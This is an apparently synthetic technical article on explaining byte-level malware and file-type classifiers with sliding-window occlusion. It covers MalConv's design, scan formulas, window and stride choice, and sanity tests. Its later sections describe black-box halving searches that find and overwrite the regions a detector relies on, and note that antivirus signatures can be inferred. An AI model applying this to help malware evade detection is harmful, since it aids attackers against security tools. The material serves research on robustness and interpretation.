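# Sliding-window occlusion of byte-level file classifiers and its use in checking SHAP attributions

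## Classifiers that read files as raw bytes

A byte-level file classifier takes the raw bytes of a file and returns a score, such as the probability that the file is malware. It learns which patterns to use from labelled examples, without a list of features supplied by its designers. Sliding-window occlusion measures which parts of a file affect the score by overwriting one stretch of bytes, running the model again, recording how much the score changes, and repeating this at successive positions along the file. SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, addresses a closely related question but requires more computation and more assumptions, and an occlusion map can be used to check its results.

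Every file is a sequence of bytes, and each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255. A byte's meaning depends on its context. For example, 232 can begin a function-call instruction in x86 machine code or represent a light pixel in an uncompressed grey image.

### The layout of a Windows program

Most research on byte-level classifiers concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with a DOS header, left over from Microsoft's older operating system. Modern Windows uses only the header's first two bytes, which are the letters MZ, and the value at offset 60 (0x3c in hexadecimal), which gives the position of the PE header (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*).

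The PE header begins with the letters PE and two zero bytes. The COFF header follows, a short block of metadata that gives the processor type and the number of sections. The optional header comes next and, despite its name, is present in every runnable program. The loader, the part of Windows that copies a program into memory, reads this header for the information it needs to start the program, such as the address of the first instruction. The section table then lists each section's name, size, position in the file and position in memory.

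The sections hold the file's contents. By convention, machine code goes into a section named .text, global variables into .data, and icons and similar material into .rsrc. According to Microsoft's documentation, a section's size on disk must be a multiple of the file alignment, which is often 512 bytes. The contents rarely fill an exact multiple, so filler makes up the difference. A section with 1,300 bytes of code takes up 1,536 bytes on disk, and the last 236 are slack bytes that do nothing. Anything after the last section is the overlay. Windows does not load the overlay into memory with the rest, but a program can open its own file and read it, and many installers keep their compressed contents there.

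### MalConv, step by step

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, the best-known byte-level classifier. MalConv is a neural network designed to read a whole program of up to about two million bytes. Earlier attempts had either covered only part of the file or performed worse than simpler methods.

Files differ in length, but the network needs a fixed-length input, so preprocessing truncates longer files and pads shorter ones with an extra token, numbered 256. Real bytes only take values from 0 to 255, so padding can't be confused with file content. The padding token brings the vocabulary to 257 symbols.

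An embedding layer then replaces each symbol with a vector of eight numbers, which the network adjusts during training. The file becomes a table with two million rows and eight columns.

Next comes the convolution. A filter is a set of weights that turns a block of the table into one number: multiply every entry by its weight and add up the products. MalConv's filters are 500 bytes wide and move 500 bytes at a time, so the blocks do not overlap and a full-length file yields 4,000 of them. There are two sets of 128 filters. One set produces values *a*. The other produces gates *g*, which the sigmoid function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. For block *t* and filter *k* the result is

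h(t, k) = a(t, k) × σ(g(t, k))

A gate near 0 suppresses the value and a gate near 1 lets it through.

Global max pooling keeps, for each filter, only the largest value anywhere in the file:

m(k) = maximum of h(t, k) over all blocks t

This reduces 512,000 numbers to 128. A dense layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns the 128 numbers into the score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as malware. At most 128 blocks, or 64,000 bytes out of two million, therefore determine a file's score. Overwriting any other block does not change the score unless the fill activates a filter.

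Published parameter counts for MalConv differ. Raff and colleagues reported 134,632 trainable parameters in 2017, whereas Raff, Fleshman and colleagues gave about one million in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020). The larger figure fits the design, since two sets of 128 filters with 500 × 8 weights each already come to 1,024,000. Many later versions use a block width of 512 bytes instead of 500, because compilers align code on powers of two and the change improves results.

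The wide filters differ from those in image networks, which stack many layers of narrow ones. Memory was one reason for using them, since storing the output of narrow filters at two million positions took more memory than the graphics processors had. The 2017 team also tried up to 13 layers, but performance only fell. Training on separate chunks of a file failed too. Accuracy reached 95% on the training data but only 65% to 80% on new data, because most chunks of a malicious program are ordinary code, and a network trained to label them as malware memorises them.

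Max pooling addresses the same problem, because a revealing feature may occur only once in a file and averaging over 4,000 blocks would dilute it. The maximum also doesn't depend on where the feature occurs, which suits a format whose parts can appear in almost any order as long as the pointers to them are correct.

### Byte n-grams and deeper networks

Before MalConv, the usual way to classify raw bytes was to count n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive bytes. A program extracts the most informative runs from the training files, and a simple classifier gives each run a weight. Such a model is easy to inspect, but it ignores where runs occur in the file, and a run no longer matches if one of its bytes changes. With two million training files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on malware and on harmless files) of 94.0% on a test set from public sources, compared with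 82.6% for n-grams. On files from an antivirus company, the n-gram model was slightly more accurate, at 91.6% compared with 90.9%. The neural network's advantage was on files from a source it had not trained on.

Deep networks did work on shorter inputs. In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) studied a design that Johns had proposed. It takes the first 100 KB of a file, fills out shorter files with a padding token, and embeds each symbol in ten dimensions. Five convolution layers alternate with five pooling layers, and a single dense layer produces the score. The first layer's 96 filters are 11 bytes wide, enough for a few machine instructions or part of a function name, and move one byte at a time, which gives 102,390 positions. Each later layer combines the output of the one before, so deeper features cover more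 bytes and are more abstract, whereas MalConv classifies the whole file directly from 500-byte blocks.

Coull and Gardner trained the network on 7.27 million files in one run and 15.62 million in another, and tested it on 16.55 million newer files. The smaller training set produced the better classifier, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) of 0.943 against 0.919. Malware made up 50% of the smaller set and 20% of the larger one, so size alone may not explain the difference.

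MalConv's successor kept the shallow design and removed the length limit. Raff and colleagues noticed that after max pooling, only the blocks that give each filter its highest response matter for training, so the network can scan a file piece by piece, keep those blocks and discard the rest. Memory use then no longer grows with file length, and the network can process programs of more than 100 MB. The successor also added global channel gating, which turns features up or down according to a summary of the entire file. In the original network, a filter's response to a block depends only on that block.

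### File types and files valid in two formats

These designs are not specific to malware. Libmagic, the classic tool for identifying file types, checks hand-written byte patterns at fixed offsets. Google's Magika replaces these rules with a network of about one million parameters that takes three 512-byte windows as input, from the beginning, middle and end of the file. This is convenient for an occlusion study because overwriting bytes outside those windows does not change the network's input.

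*MIMELENS* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a family of transformers, networks in which every position can use information from every other, that assign one of 125 types to a chunk cut from anywhere in a file. On the beginnings of complete files, one version of MimeLens was right 82.9% of the time and Magika 72.2%, after adjusting for differences in naming. On random 4 KB blocks from a disk image, they were right 26.6% and 11.2% of the time. All the reference labels came from libmagic, so the comparison measures agreement with libmagic, whose labels were used to train MimeLens but not Magika. *pico-type* (Kishore, 2026) describes another small model, with about 1.5 million parameters, that predicts seven properties at once from 1,024 bytes, including the programming language and whether passwords or keys are present. It uses the value 0 for padding, so it cannot distinguish a real zero byte from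 a missing one.

Some files are valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that is also a script. A scanner that recognises only the picture may never examine the script. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) adapted MalConv into PolyConv, which detects such files. Because a hidden script can be very short, they cut the filter width from 512 bytes to 16 and the step to 8. They also raised the number of filters to 512 and removed the gates. On their test set, PolyConv's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.99998, where 1 is perfect. An unmodified MalConv retrained for the task did nearly as well, at 0.99989.

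### Byte-level models in 2026

Commercial malware detectors still rely mostly on hand-made features. In the slides for *Beyond Raw Bytes*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) call such features the industry standard and describe raw-byte models as "intriguing to researchers". In the paper, they attribute the small size of these models to the difficulty of processing very long sequences. They pretrain larger networks on program code, as language models are trained on text, and use a MalConv variant with global channel gating as the raw-byte baseline.

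Kurlandski and colleagues also found that the data behind many published accuracy figures contains many duplicates. Only 720,000 of the 1.9 million malware samples in a widely used public collection had distinct code, so near-copies of training files turn up in test sets. Removing the duplicates lowered the baseline's accuracy at detecting malware only from 97.6% to 97.0%, but its balanced accuracy at naming the malware family fell from 59.2% to 40.7%.

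In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) fine-tuned a transformer, pretrained on the bytes of image files, to classify programs from their raw bytes. They report 98.35% accuracy using the first 50,000 bytes of each program, against 95.71% for MalConv and 97.98% for AvastNet, a convolutional network from the antivirus company Avast. The lead over AvastNet is small, and a separate comparison of input lengths in the same paper reports 98.13% for the transformer at 50,000 bytes. Among files whose bytes look nearly random, as compressed and encrypted data do, the transformer raised false alarms on 14.24% of the harmless ones.

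*Large Byte Model* (Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the security company CrowdStrike, describes a model that answers questions about programs in English. It extends an existing language model with 5,120 new tokens, each standing for a frequent byte or run of bytes, and reads programs in chunks of 128 KB. It identified the processor architecture with 98% accuracy and the malware family with 69%. The training data left out compressed and encrypted programs, and only a limited number of analysts have access so far. Occlusion is less precise on such a model, because overwriting a few bytes can change how the tokenizer groups their neighbours.

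MalConv is a historical standard that newer networks outperform. It remains a common test bed because it is small and well documented, and because researchers have already studied its inner workings in several ways.

### Why bytes are hard to explain

Byte values are categories, unlike pixel values, which are quantities. A pixel value of 101 is slightly brighter than 100, but in machine code bytes 116 and 117 are opposite instructions, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal", and in text they are the letters t and u. MalConv therefore embeds bytes instead of treating them as numbers. The difference also affects how a classifier can be explained, because a grey patch is a plausible replacement for a hidden part of an image, but there is no average byte that could replace a hidden one.

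Byte position also matters because programs contain pointers to specific offsets. Deleting one byte near the start of a program shifts everything after it, so the offsets in the headers point to the wrong places. An experiment on a file therefore has to overwrite bytes and keep the file's length unchanged. Even then, the overwritten bytes may have contained a pointer to a location a megabyte away.

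The remaining obstacle is the number of bytes. A file can have two million, each with a negligible effect on the score. The training labels apply only to whole files and don't mark which bytes are malicious, so there is usually no ground truth for checking an explanation.

Feature attribution explains a single prediction by assigning each input feature a number for its contribution. These numbers are easy to find in a linear model, where the score is b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. They are measured against a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Demetrio and colleagues give a black image and an empty sentence as examples. Feature *i* contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the scores of x and x′.

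In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is more than one way to divide the score among them. Suppose that a score rises by 0.6 only when a program contains both encryption code and code that opens files. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and attributes the full 0.6 to each, while the Shapley value gives each 0.3. Each result is correct under its method's own definition. A feature can be a single byte, a section of the file or a block of fixed size. With millions of bytes, some grouping is hard to avoid.

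## How a sliding-window occlusion scan works

Sliding-window occlusion groups bytes by position, so each feature is the stretch of the file that the window covers. The scan has three settings. The window size *w* is the number of bytes hidden in each query, the stride *s* is the distance the window moves between queries, and the fill *r* is what replaces the hidden bytes. The classifier's score *f* can be a probability or a logit.

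### Definition

Let x be a file of L bytes, numbered from 0 to L − 1. Window *j* starts at byte j × s and covers *w* bytes, or fewer if the file ends first. The occluded copy x⁽ʲ⁾ has the fill at those positions and the original bytes everywhere else, so its length is still L. The score drop of window *j* is

D(j) = f(x) − f(x⁽ʲ⁾)

A positive drop means that hiding the bytes lowered the score, and a negative drop means that hiding them raised it. The occlusion map is a plot of the drops against position.

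The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the same difference for images as f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), where *m* is 1 at every hidden position and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Multiplying by zero turns a hidden pixel black. In a file, it would set a hidden byte to 0, which is one of several possible fill values.

If the stride is smaller than the window, the windows overlap and most bytes lie in more than one. To get one value per byte, average the drops of all the windows that cover it:

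v(i) = (1 / n(i)) × the sum of D(j) over every window *j* that covers byte *i*

Here n(i) is the number of those windows. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses the same count in its formal definition of occlusion, and Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, computes the same average. In pseudocode, the whole scan is:

```
base = score(x)
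total = L zeros
count = L zeros
for j = 0, 1, ..., ceil((L - w) / s):
    start = j * s
    end = min(start + w, L)
    y = copy of x
    y[start:end] = fill
    drop[j] = base - score(y)
    add drop[j] to total[start:end]
    add 1 to count[start:end]
value = total / count
```

The scan assigns each window's full drop to every byte in the window, including bytes that did not contribute to it, so the average v(i) does not measure the effect of hiding byte *i* alone.

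### A worked example

For a program of 1,000,000 bytes, a window of 2,048 bytes and a stride of 1,024 bytes, full windows start at bytes 0, 1,024, 2,048 and so on up to 997,376, which makes 975 positions. The last of these windows ends at byte 999,423 and leaves the final 576 bytes uncovered. One more window, starting at byte 998,400, covers them, but it is only 1,600 bytes long because the file ends there. The classifier therefore scores 976 occluded copies plus the intact file.

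Software differs in how it handles the end of the input. Captum shortens the last window, as in this example. MATLAB has a setting that skips any window that would run past the end, so the last bytes can go untested. Moving the last window back to start at byte 997,952 keeps it at full size and still covers those bytes.

Suppose the intact program gets a logit of 3.0, which corresponds to a 0.953 probability of being malware. The scores in this table are made up, and every window not listed has a drop of zero.

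| Window | Hidden bytes | Logit | Drop in logit | Probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.0 | – | 0.953 | – |
| 0 | 0–2,047 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.769 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 1,024–3,071 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.010 |
| 611 | 625,664–627,711 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| 612 | 626,688–628,735 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 975 | 998,400–999,999 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.971 | −0.018 |

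Hiding the start of the file lowers the logit the most. Window 1 hides half of those bytes but lowers the logit by only 0.2, so most of the evidence there is probably in the first 1,024 bytes, which usually include the headers.

Windows 611 and 612 have similar drops, while windows 610 and 613 have none. The simplest explanation is that the evidence lies in the 1,024 bytes that windows 611 and 612 share, from 626,688 to 627,711. Averaging gives those bytes a value of 0.95. It also gives 0.45 to the 1,024 bytes before them and 0.5 to the 1,024 bytes after them, even though hiding those bytes in windows 610 and 613 had no effect. The raw drops locate the evidence more precisely than the averages, so both are worth keeping.

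Window 975 has a negative drop, meaning that the malware score rises when the window is hidden. Window 974 hides part of the same stretch and changes nothing, which suggests that the effect comes from the final 576 bytes. Those bytes were probably evidence for the harmless class. A digital signature, which normally sits at the end of a signed program, could have that effect. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) also interpret negative values as evidence against a class, because hiding that part of the input makes the classifier more certain of the class. Alternatively, the fill itself may raise the malware score. A scan without the extra window at the end would have missed this region.

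### Query cost

The number of occluded copies is

N = ⌈(L − w) / s⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Captum's source code uses this formula. For a long file N is close to L / s, so halving the stride doubles the cost, while the window size hardly matters. At a stride of 1, which is Captum's default, the example would need 997,953 copies instead of 976. Even 976 copies of a one-megabyte file add up to almost a gigabyte of input.

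Gibert and Manya (2025) faced the same problem in *BYTESHIELD*, which defends malware detectors with a sliding mask. The defence classifies many masked copies of a program and calls it malware if enough of them look malicious. For a 1,000,000-byte file and a 500,000-byte mask, they count 500,000 copies at a stride of 1 byte, 500 at a stride of 1,000 and 50 at a stride of 10,000. They consider a stride of 1 infeasible in practice. Their formula omits the final + 1, and at a stride of 10,000, 50 masks would leave the last 10,000 bytes uncovered. Their pseudocode does cover them, because it counts from 0 to 50 inclusive and so produces a 51st copy.

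A random fill can require even more computation, because a single random replacement may have an unusual effect and researchers often average over several. Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten replacements for each position of a window 10 pixels wide. One image took an average of 20, 30 or 70 minutes on 2017 hardware, depending on the network. Scoring several copies in one batch makes a scan faster on a graphics processor but does not reduce the number of copies to score.

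For some networks, the scan takes far less computation if the program has access to the weights. The original MalConv processes each block separately, so a program can store all the responses once, recompute only the blocks that each window touches, and take the maximum again. In the example file, a window of 2,048 bytes touches five or six of the 2,000 blocks. The result is the same as a full query's. The shortcut doesn't work for the versions with global channel gating, because every response in those versions depends on the whole file.

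Finding only the most important region does not require a full scan. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) used a halving search, in which the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the file's length. Such a search returns one region rather than a map of the whole file.

### Choosing the window and the stride

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report these assumptions with their results. The choice of window size is one of the most consequential assumptions in an occlusion scan.

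A window that is too small misses evidence that extends over many bytes. A MalConv filter adds up contributions from a 500-byte block, so hiding ten of those bytes may remove only a small part of the response. Even hiding the whole block may have little effect, because the filter's maximum then falls to the next-highest block. If that block is adjacent and similar, only a window that covers both will produce a clear drop. A window that is too large captures such evidence but cannot show where in the window it lies.

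Image studies show how much window size matters. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, but the pattern of positive and negative values was hard to interpret. They preferred windows 10 pixels wide and found that very large ones blurred the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and recommends 35. In an example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the map is concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. These studies used different networks and fills, so their preferred sizes are not directly comparable, and none carries over to bytes.

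Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the results for large windows are not simple averages of those for small ones. Because bytes interact, hiding 2,048 of them at once can have a very different effect from hiding them in four separate parts. A region that stands out at several window sizes is a more reliable finding than one that appears at a single size.

For Windows programs, Fleshman and colleagues chose a target size of 2,048 bytes, and the region they hid averaged less than 0.5% of the file. Gibert and Manya used masks of 10% to 50% of the file, which suits a defence but is far too coarse for an explanation. They applied the sliding mask to a MalConv model trained without masked files, and counted a program as malware if the model classified at least one masked copy as malicious. This rule raised false alarms on 8.8% of harmless programs with 10% masks and on 15.2% with 50% masks,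 even though larger masks produce fewer copies per file and so fewer chances of a false alarm. Some of these alarms may have occurred because the mask hid real evidence of harmlessness. Gibert and Manya attribute them to the network's lack of training on incomplete files, and after training on masked files the rate was between 1.5% and 2.4% for all mask sizes. In an ordinary classifier, part of the effect of a very large window may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of specific bytes.

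The window should also line up with the blocks that the network reads. In the worked example, window 1 starts at byte 1,024. In a MalConv with 500-byte blocks, it hides 476 bytes of one block, all of the next three, and 72 bytes of a fifth. The two partly hidden blocks now mix original bytes with fill, and the filters may respond to them more strongly or more weakly than before. This makes the map less precise, because part of the drop comes from blocks that the window only partly covers. A window of 2,000 bytes with a stride of 1,000 avoids the problem. The original setting of 2,048 and 1,024 also avoids it in later versions of the network with 512-byte blocks, since each window then covers exactly four blocks.

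Windows of 512 bytes, or a multiple of 512, also match the usual file alignment of PE files, so a window can end where a section ends. If the network reads the file in 500-byte blocks, the windows can't match both the network and the file format throughout, and matching the network is more important for a map of what the network uses. Alignment matters much less for networks with narrow filters that move one byte at a time, such as the one Coull and Gardner studied, because a window disturbs only a few extra positions at each edge.

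The stride determines how finely the scan can locate a change. A stride of half the window, as in the example, lets the analyst compare neighbouring windows but takes twice as much computation as windows laid end to end. If the stride exceeds the window, the scan skips some bytes, and Captum does not accept such settings. According to the documentation for *SlidingWindow* in xaitk-saliency, another explanation library, coverage is also uneven whenever the stride does not divide the window size exactly. With a window of 2,048 and a stride of 1,500, for instance, some bytes fall in two windows and others in only one. Summing the drops would produce stripes unrelated to the file. Averaging removes that bias, but some values still rest on one measurement and others on two.

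All of this applies to windows that cover a continuous stretch of the file. Some researchers instead arrange a program's bytes in rows to form a grey image and classify that. Brosolo, P and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, computed occlusion maps and SHAP values for such a network. A square patch on the image hides many separate stretches of the file. If the image is 1,024 pixels wide, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels hides 32 stretches of 32 bytes, each starting 1,024 bytes after the one before. The patch hides as many bytes as a 1,024-byte window in a raw-byte scan, but their effects are not comparable.

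### Probability, logit or label

Many classifiers return a probability, which can conceal large effects because the sigmoid function that turns a logit *z* into a probability *p* is almost flat at both ends. Suppose that hiding a region lowers the logit by 4. If the logit falls from 2 to −2, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.119. If it falls from 12 to 8, the probability falls from 0.999994 to 0.999665, a drop of 0.0003 that is too small to see on a plot. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, any logit above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, so a fall from 25 to 20 doesn't change the probability at all.

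Malware detectors are often very confident, so a nearly flat map of probability changes may mean that the file has no important region, or only that the probability is saturated. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), distinguishes the two cases. In the worked example, hiding the start of the file lowers the logit from 3.0 to 1.2, which reduces the odds of malware from about 20 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

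If a detector reports only probabilities, one can compute the log-odds from them, as Zintgraf and colleagues did. They used base-2 logarithms, so a drop of 1 means the odds halved. The log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, so they replaced *p* with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. This correction keeps the log-odds finite but cannot recover differences lost when the probabilities were rounded.

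Models that distinguish many classes, such as file-type classifiers, compute one raw score per class, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An occlusion scan can measure the change in either the raw score or the probability. The probability of a class can fall because there is less evidence for it or because another class has gained, while the raw score reflects only the class itself. *Occlusion sensitivity*, from the documentation for the explanation library Xplique, defines the method using the raw score.

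Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps of raw scores with maps of probabilities for a photograph of an elephant whose three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike because the same features support all three classes, but the probability maps differed and showed that the ears were decisive. Similarly, for a source file that could be C or C++, a map of the raw score for C would show what makes the file look like C, while a map of the probability would show what makes it look like C rather than C++.

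Someone who wants to know whether a region decides the verdict should compare the score with the detector's threshold instead of relying on the change in the logit, because a drop from 12 to 8 does not change the verdict.

Some commercial scanners return only a label, malware or harmless, so occluding a window either changes the verdict or doesn't. In the worked example, no window brings the probability below 0.5, so a label-only scan would produce an empty map even though the start of the file contributes a great deal. An empty map shows only that occluding any single window isn't enough to change the verdict.

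### Bytes the model never reads

Overwriting a byte that the model never reads must give a drop of exactly zero, so such bytes can be used to test the scan. They include every byte past MalConv's input limit, and every byte after the first 100 KB for the network that Coull and Gardner studied. The byte version of MimeLens reads only about the first 1,022 bytes of the 4,096-byte buffer in Bommarito's benchmark, so about three quarters of the buffer can be used for this test.

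Magika allows a stricter test because it uses only three 512-byte samples. In a 1,000,000-byte file with the middle sample exactly at the centre, only windows 0, 487, 488 and 975 of the worked example overlap these samples. The other 972 windows must have a drop of zero.

If one of them does not, there is an error in the scan. The windows may be at the wrong offsets, or the program may have changed the file's length, which would shift Magika's middle and final samples. The network may also still be in training mode, in which dropout switches off random parts of it, so the same file gets a different score each time. Very small differences can also arise when a graphics processor handles batches of different sizes, so the intact file should go through in a batch of the same size as the occluded copies.

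A second test of the same kind uses the original bytes as the fill. Every occluded copy is then identical to the intact file, so every value in the map must be zero.

Both tests check only the mechanics of the scan, not whether the fill is reasonable or whether a drop elsewhere has the right size. A zero drop also doesn't prove that the model ignores a region, because MalConv processes every block within its limit and max pooling then discards most of them.

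### Origins in image recognition and antivirus research

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion maps to test whether an image classifier recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and plotted, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

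They also compared the maps with activity inside the network. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolution layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The output therefore does not necessarily depend on a strongly active feature. Occlusion measures this dependence directly, without access to the network's interior.

Traditional antivirus scanners look for signatures, which are often fixed byte patterns from known malware. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) inferred these signatures with a method similar to occlusion. They changed the bytes of known malware one after another and checked whether a scanner still raised the alarm. If it didn't, the changed byte was relevant to the signature. They wanted to show that attackers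 could misuse weak signatures. Across four commercial products, simple combinations of byte patterns could approximate 38% of the signatures they derived. Several of the patterns matched text strings or traces of packers (tools that compress programs) and had little to do with what the malware did.

Changing one byte at a time works for many signatures because an exact pattern no longer matches if any of its bytes is different. It fails when either of two patterns is enough to trigger detection, since no single change will prevent it. Wressnegger and colleagues note that recovering the exact signature would require testing all combinations of bytes. The problem is larger for learned classifiers, which can use evidence from many parts of a file. Fleshman and colleagues extended the technique from single bytes to continuous regions and used it to test byte-level classifiers alongside commercial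 antivirus products.

Fleshman and colleagues describe the method as a black-box attack, since it uses only the detector's output to search for a change that lowers the malware score. An occluded program usually no longer runs, because the overwritten bytes may have contained code or pointers. They acknowledge that a real attacker would still have to alter the region without breaking the program.

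The occluded file does not need to run for the scan to explain the classifier's score, because the classifier only reads the file. However, whether the file still runs does affect how to interpret a drop in the score. Fleshman and colleagues accept that the overwritten bytes may have included the malicious part of the program, in which case a lower score can be a correct response to a file that has become harmless.

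## Occlusion as a robustness test: the 2018 study of malware detectors

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman and colleagues applied targeted occlusion to byte-level malware detectors to test robustness, not to explain individual scores. They wanted to compare learned models with commercial antivirus products. Accuracy alone is not very informative in this comparison because the products are based on different and probably much larger collections of files. The team therefore measured each detector's accuracy on a fixed set of files, altered the files, and measured it again. The drop in accuracy indicates how much a detector depends on what the alteration removed.

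### The halving search

The search starts with two copies of the file, one with its first half overwritten and the other with its second half overwritten. The detector scores both. The search selects the half that lowers the score more when overwritten, restores everything else, and splits the selected half in two. It repeats these steps until the region is at most the target size, 2,048 bytes in this study.

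For a file of 1,000,000 bytes, eight rounds take 16 queries and narrow the region to 3,906 bytes. A ninth round brings the total to 18 queries and narrows the region to 1,953 bytes, within the range of 1,024 to 2,048 bytes that Fleshman and colleagues report. A full scan with a stride of 1,024 bytes needs 976 occluded copies of the file. Doubling the file's length doubles the number of copies the scan needs but adds only two queries to the search.

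The printed pseudocode needs two corrections. It stops after the eighth round, and it moves the midpoint before it records the region's boundaries, so a search that goes left in the first round would record a start of −250,000.

In the made-up program from the worked example, the start of the file contributed 1.8 to the logit, a stretch near byte 627,000 about 0.95, and the last 576 bytes −0.5. If these effects simply add up, overwriting the first half lowers the logit by 1.8 and overwriting the second half lowers it by 0.45, so the search continues in the first half and ends at the first 1,953 bytes. That is the most important region, but the result doesn't reveal the other two.

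The search can also return the wrong region. If the start of the file were worth only 0.7, the search would still go left, because 0.7 is more than 0.45. It would miss the stronger evidence near byte 627,000, because the harmless-looking bytes at the end of the file partly cancel that evidence in the first comparison. A full scan would show all three regions.

Ties are another weakness of the search. A product that returns only a label often gives the same output for both halves, and so does a model whose probability has saturated at 1. Fleshman and colleagues allow ties to be broken arbitrarily, so some of the choices between halves can be random.

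### Six detectors and three kinds of occlusion

Fleshman and colleagues trained two models on about two million files from an industry collection, split almost evenly between malware and harmless programs. One was MalConv and the other was a byte n-gram model. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe an n-gram model with the same accuracy and training-set size in more detail. It starts from the million most frequent 6-byte sequences in the training files and records only whether each one is present. Training gave a non-zero weight to about 67,000 of them. The logit is

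z = b + the sum of w(g) over every n-gram *g* present in the file

where *b* is a constant and w(g) is the weight of *g*. An n-gram counts once, however often it occurs.

The other four detectors were commercial antivirus products, which appear as AV1 to AV4 because their licences forbid naming them in a published comparison. Fleshman and colleagues left out products that advertise themselves as mainly machine learning, and they switched off cloud features that could have uploaded the files. On about 80,000 intact test files, half of them malicious, the six detectors performed as follows:

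| Detector | Malware detected | Harmless files passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 90.7% | 94.1% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 99.4% | 81.6% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

These figures are baselines, not a ranking. The malware had been known for some time, so the antivirus companies had probably already used much of it in their updates.

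The occlusion test used the 40,000 malicious files. As a control, Fleshman and colleagues overwrote a randomly chosen region with random bytes, which they call undirected occlusion. In the two targeted versions, they overwrote the region found by the halving search, either with random bytes or with a stretch copied from a harmless training file. The copied bytes were meant to be the hardest test for the learned models, which had been trained on them under the label "harmless". They were also used to check that the models do not simply treat random-looking data as a sign of packing, and packing as a sign of malware.

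Fleshman and colleagues ran the search against only the n-gram model, then tested the resulting files on all six detectors. They reasoned that an adversary could not search every detector in use and that different detectors probably rely on some of the same regions.

### Results

Occlusion changed very few of the learned models' classifications. Only 0.13% of the files, about 50 out of 40,000, evaded the n-gram model, and most of these had already been close to the threshold. MalConv's detection rate barely changed under any of the three treatments.

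The antivirus products lost more than the learned models. Fleshman and colleagues show these losses in a chart without stating percentages. AV1, which detected the most malware in intact files, fell the most under all three treatments. AV4 held up best among the products but still did worse than the learned models.

Targeted random occlusion also reduced the products' detection more than undirected occlusion did. Both use random bytes, so the difference must come from the location of the occluded region. The search guided by the n-gram model therefore found regions that affect the antivirus products' detection, although occluding them hardly changed the n-gram model's own verdicts.

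The detectors may overlap in this way even if they rely on different patterns. A randomly placed region will often land on icons or filler, which few detectors use, whereas the search tends to avoid them. Antivirus products may also parse the file's structure before checking for signatures. If the hidden region includes part of the headers, a product may no longer recognise the file as a program, whereas MalConv and the n-gram model process any sequence of bytes.

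### Dispersed evidence or a wide margin

Fleshman and colleagues hypothesise that the learned models are robust because they use features dispersed through the whole file. They argue that if the models relied on one small part, replacing it with harmless bytes would have impaired detection more. Signatures are easier to break because their makers keep them specific to avoid false alarms.

The file format makes this hypothesis plausible. Malicious code in one section may need functions that the import table lists elsewhere, so the traces of one behaviour can lie far apart. The hypothesis also fits the n-gram model, which adds up many small pieces of evidence. But the experiment does not establish it, mainly because the published results include only counts of changed verdicts, without score drops.

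For the n-gram model, it is possible to write down exactly what the test measured. Random bytes almost never form one of the 67,000 weighted n-grams, because there are about 280 trillion possible 6-byte sequences. Random fill therefore only removes evidence, and the score drop in logits is

D = the sum of w(g) over every n-gram *g* that the occlusion removes completely

An n-gram that also occurs elsewhere in the file stays present, so it contributes nothing to this sum. Harmless fill can also add n-grams, whose weights are subtracted from D. Assuming a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes in both cases only if D is larger than the file's original logit.

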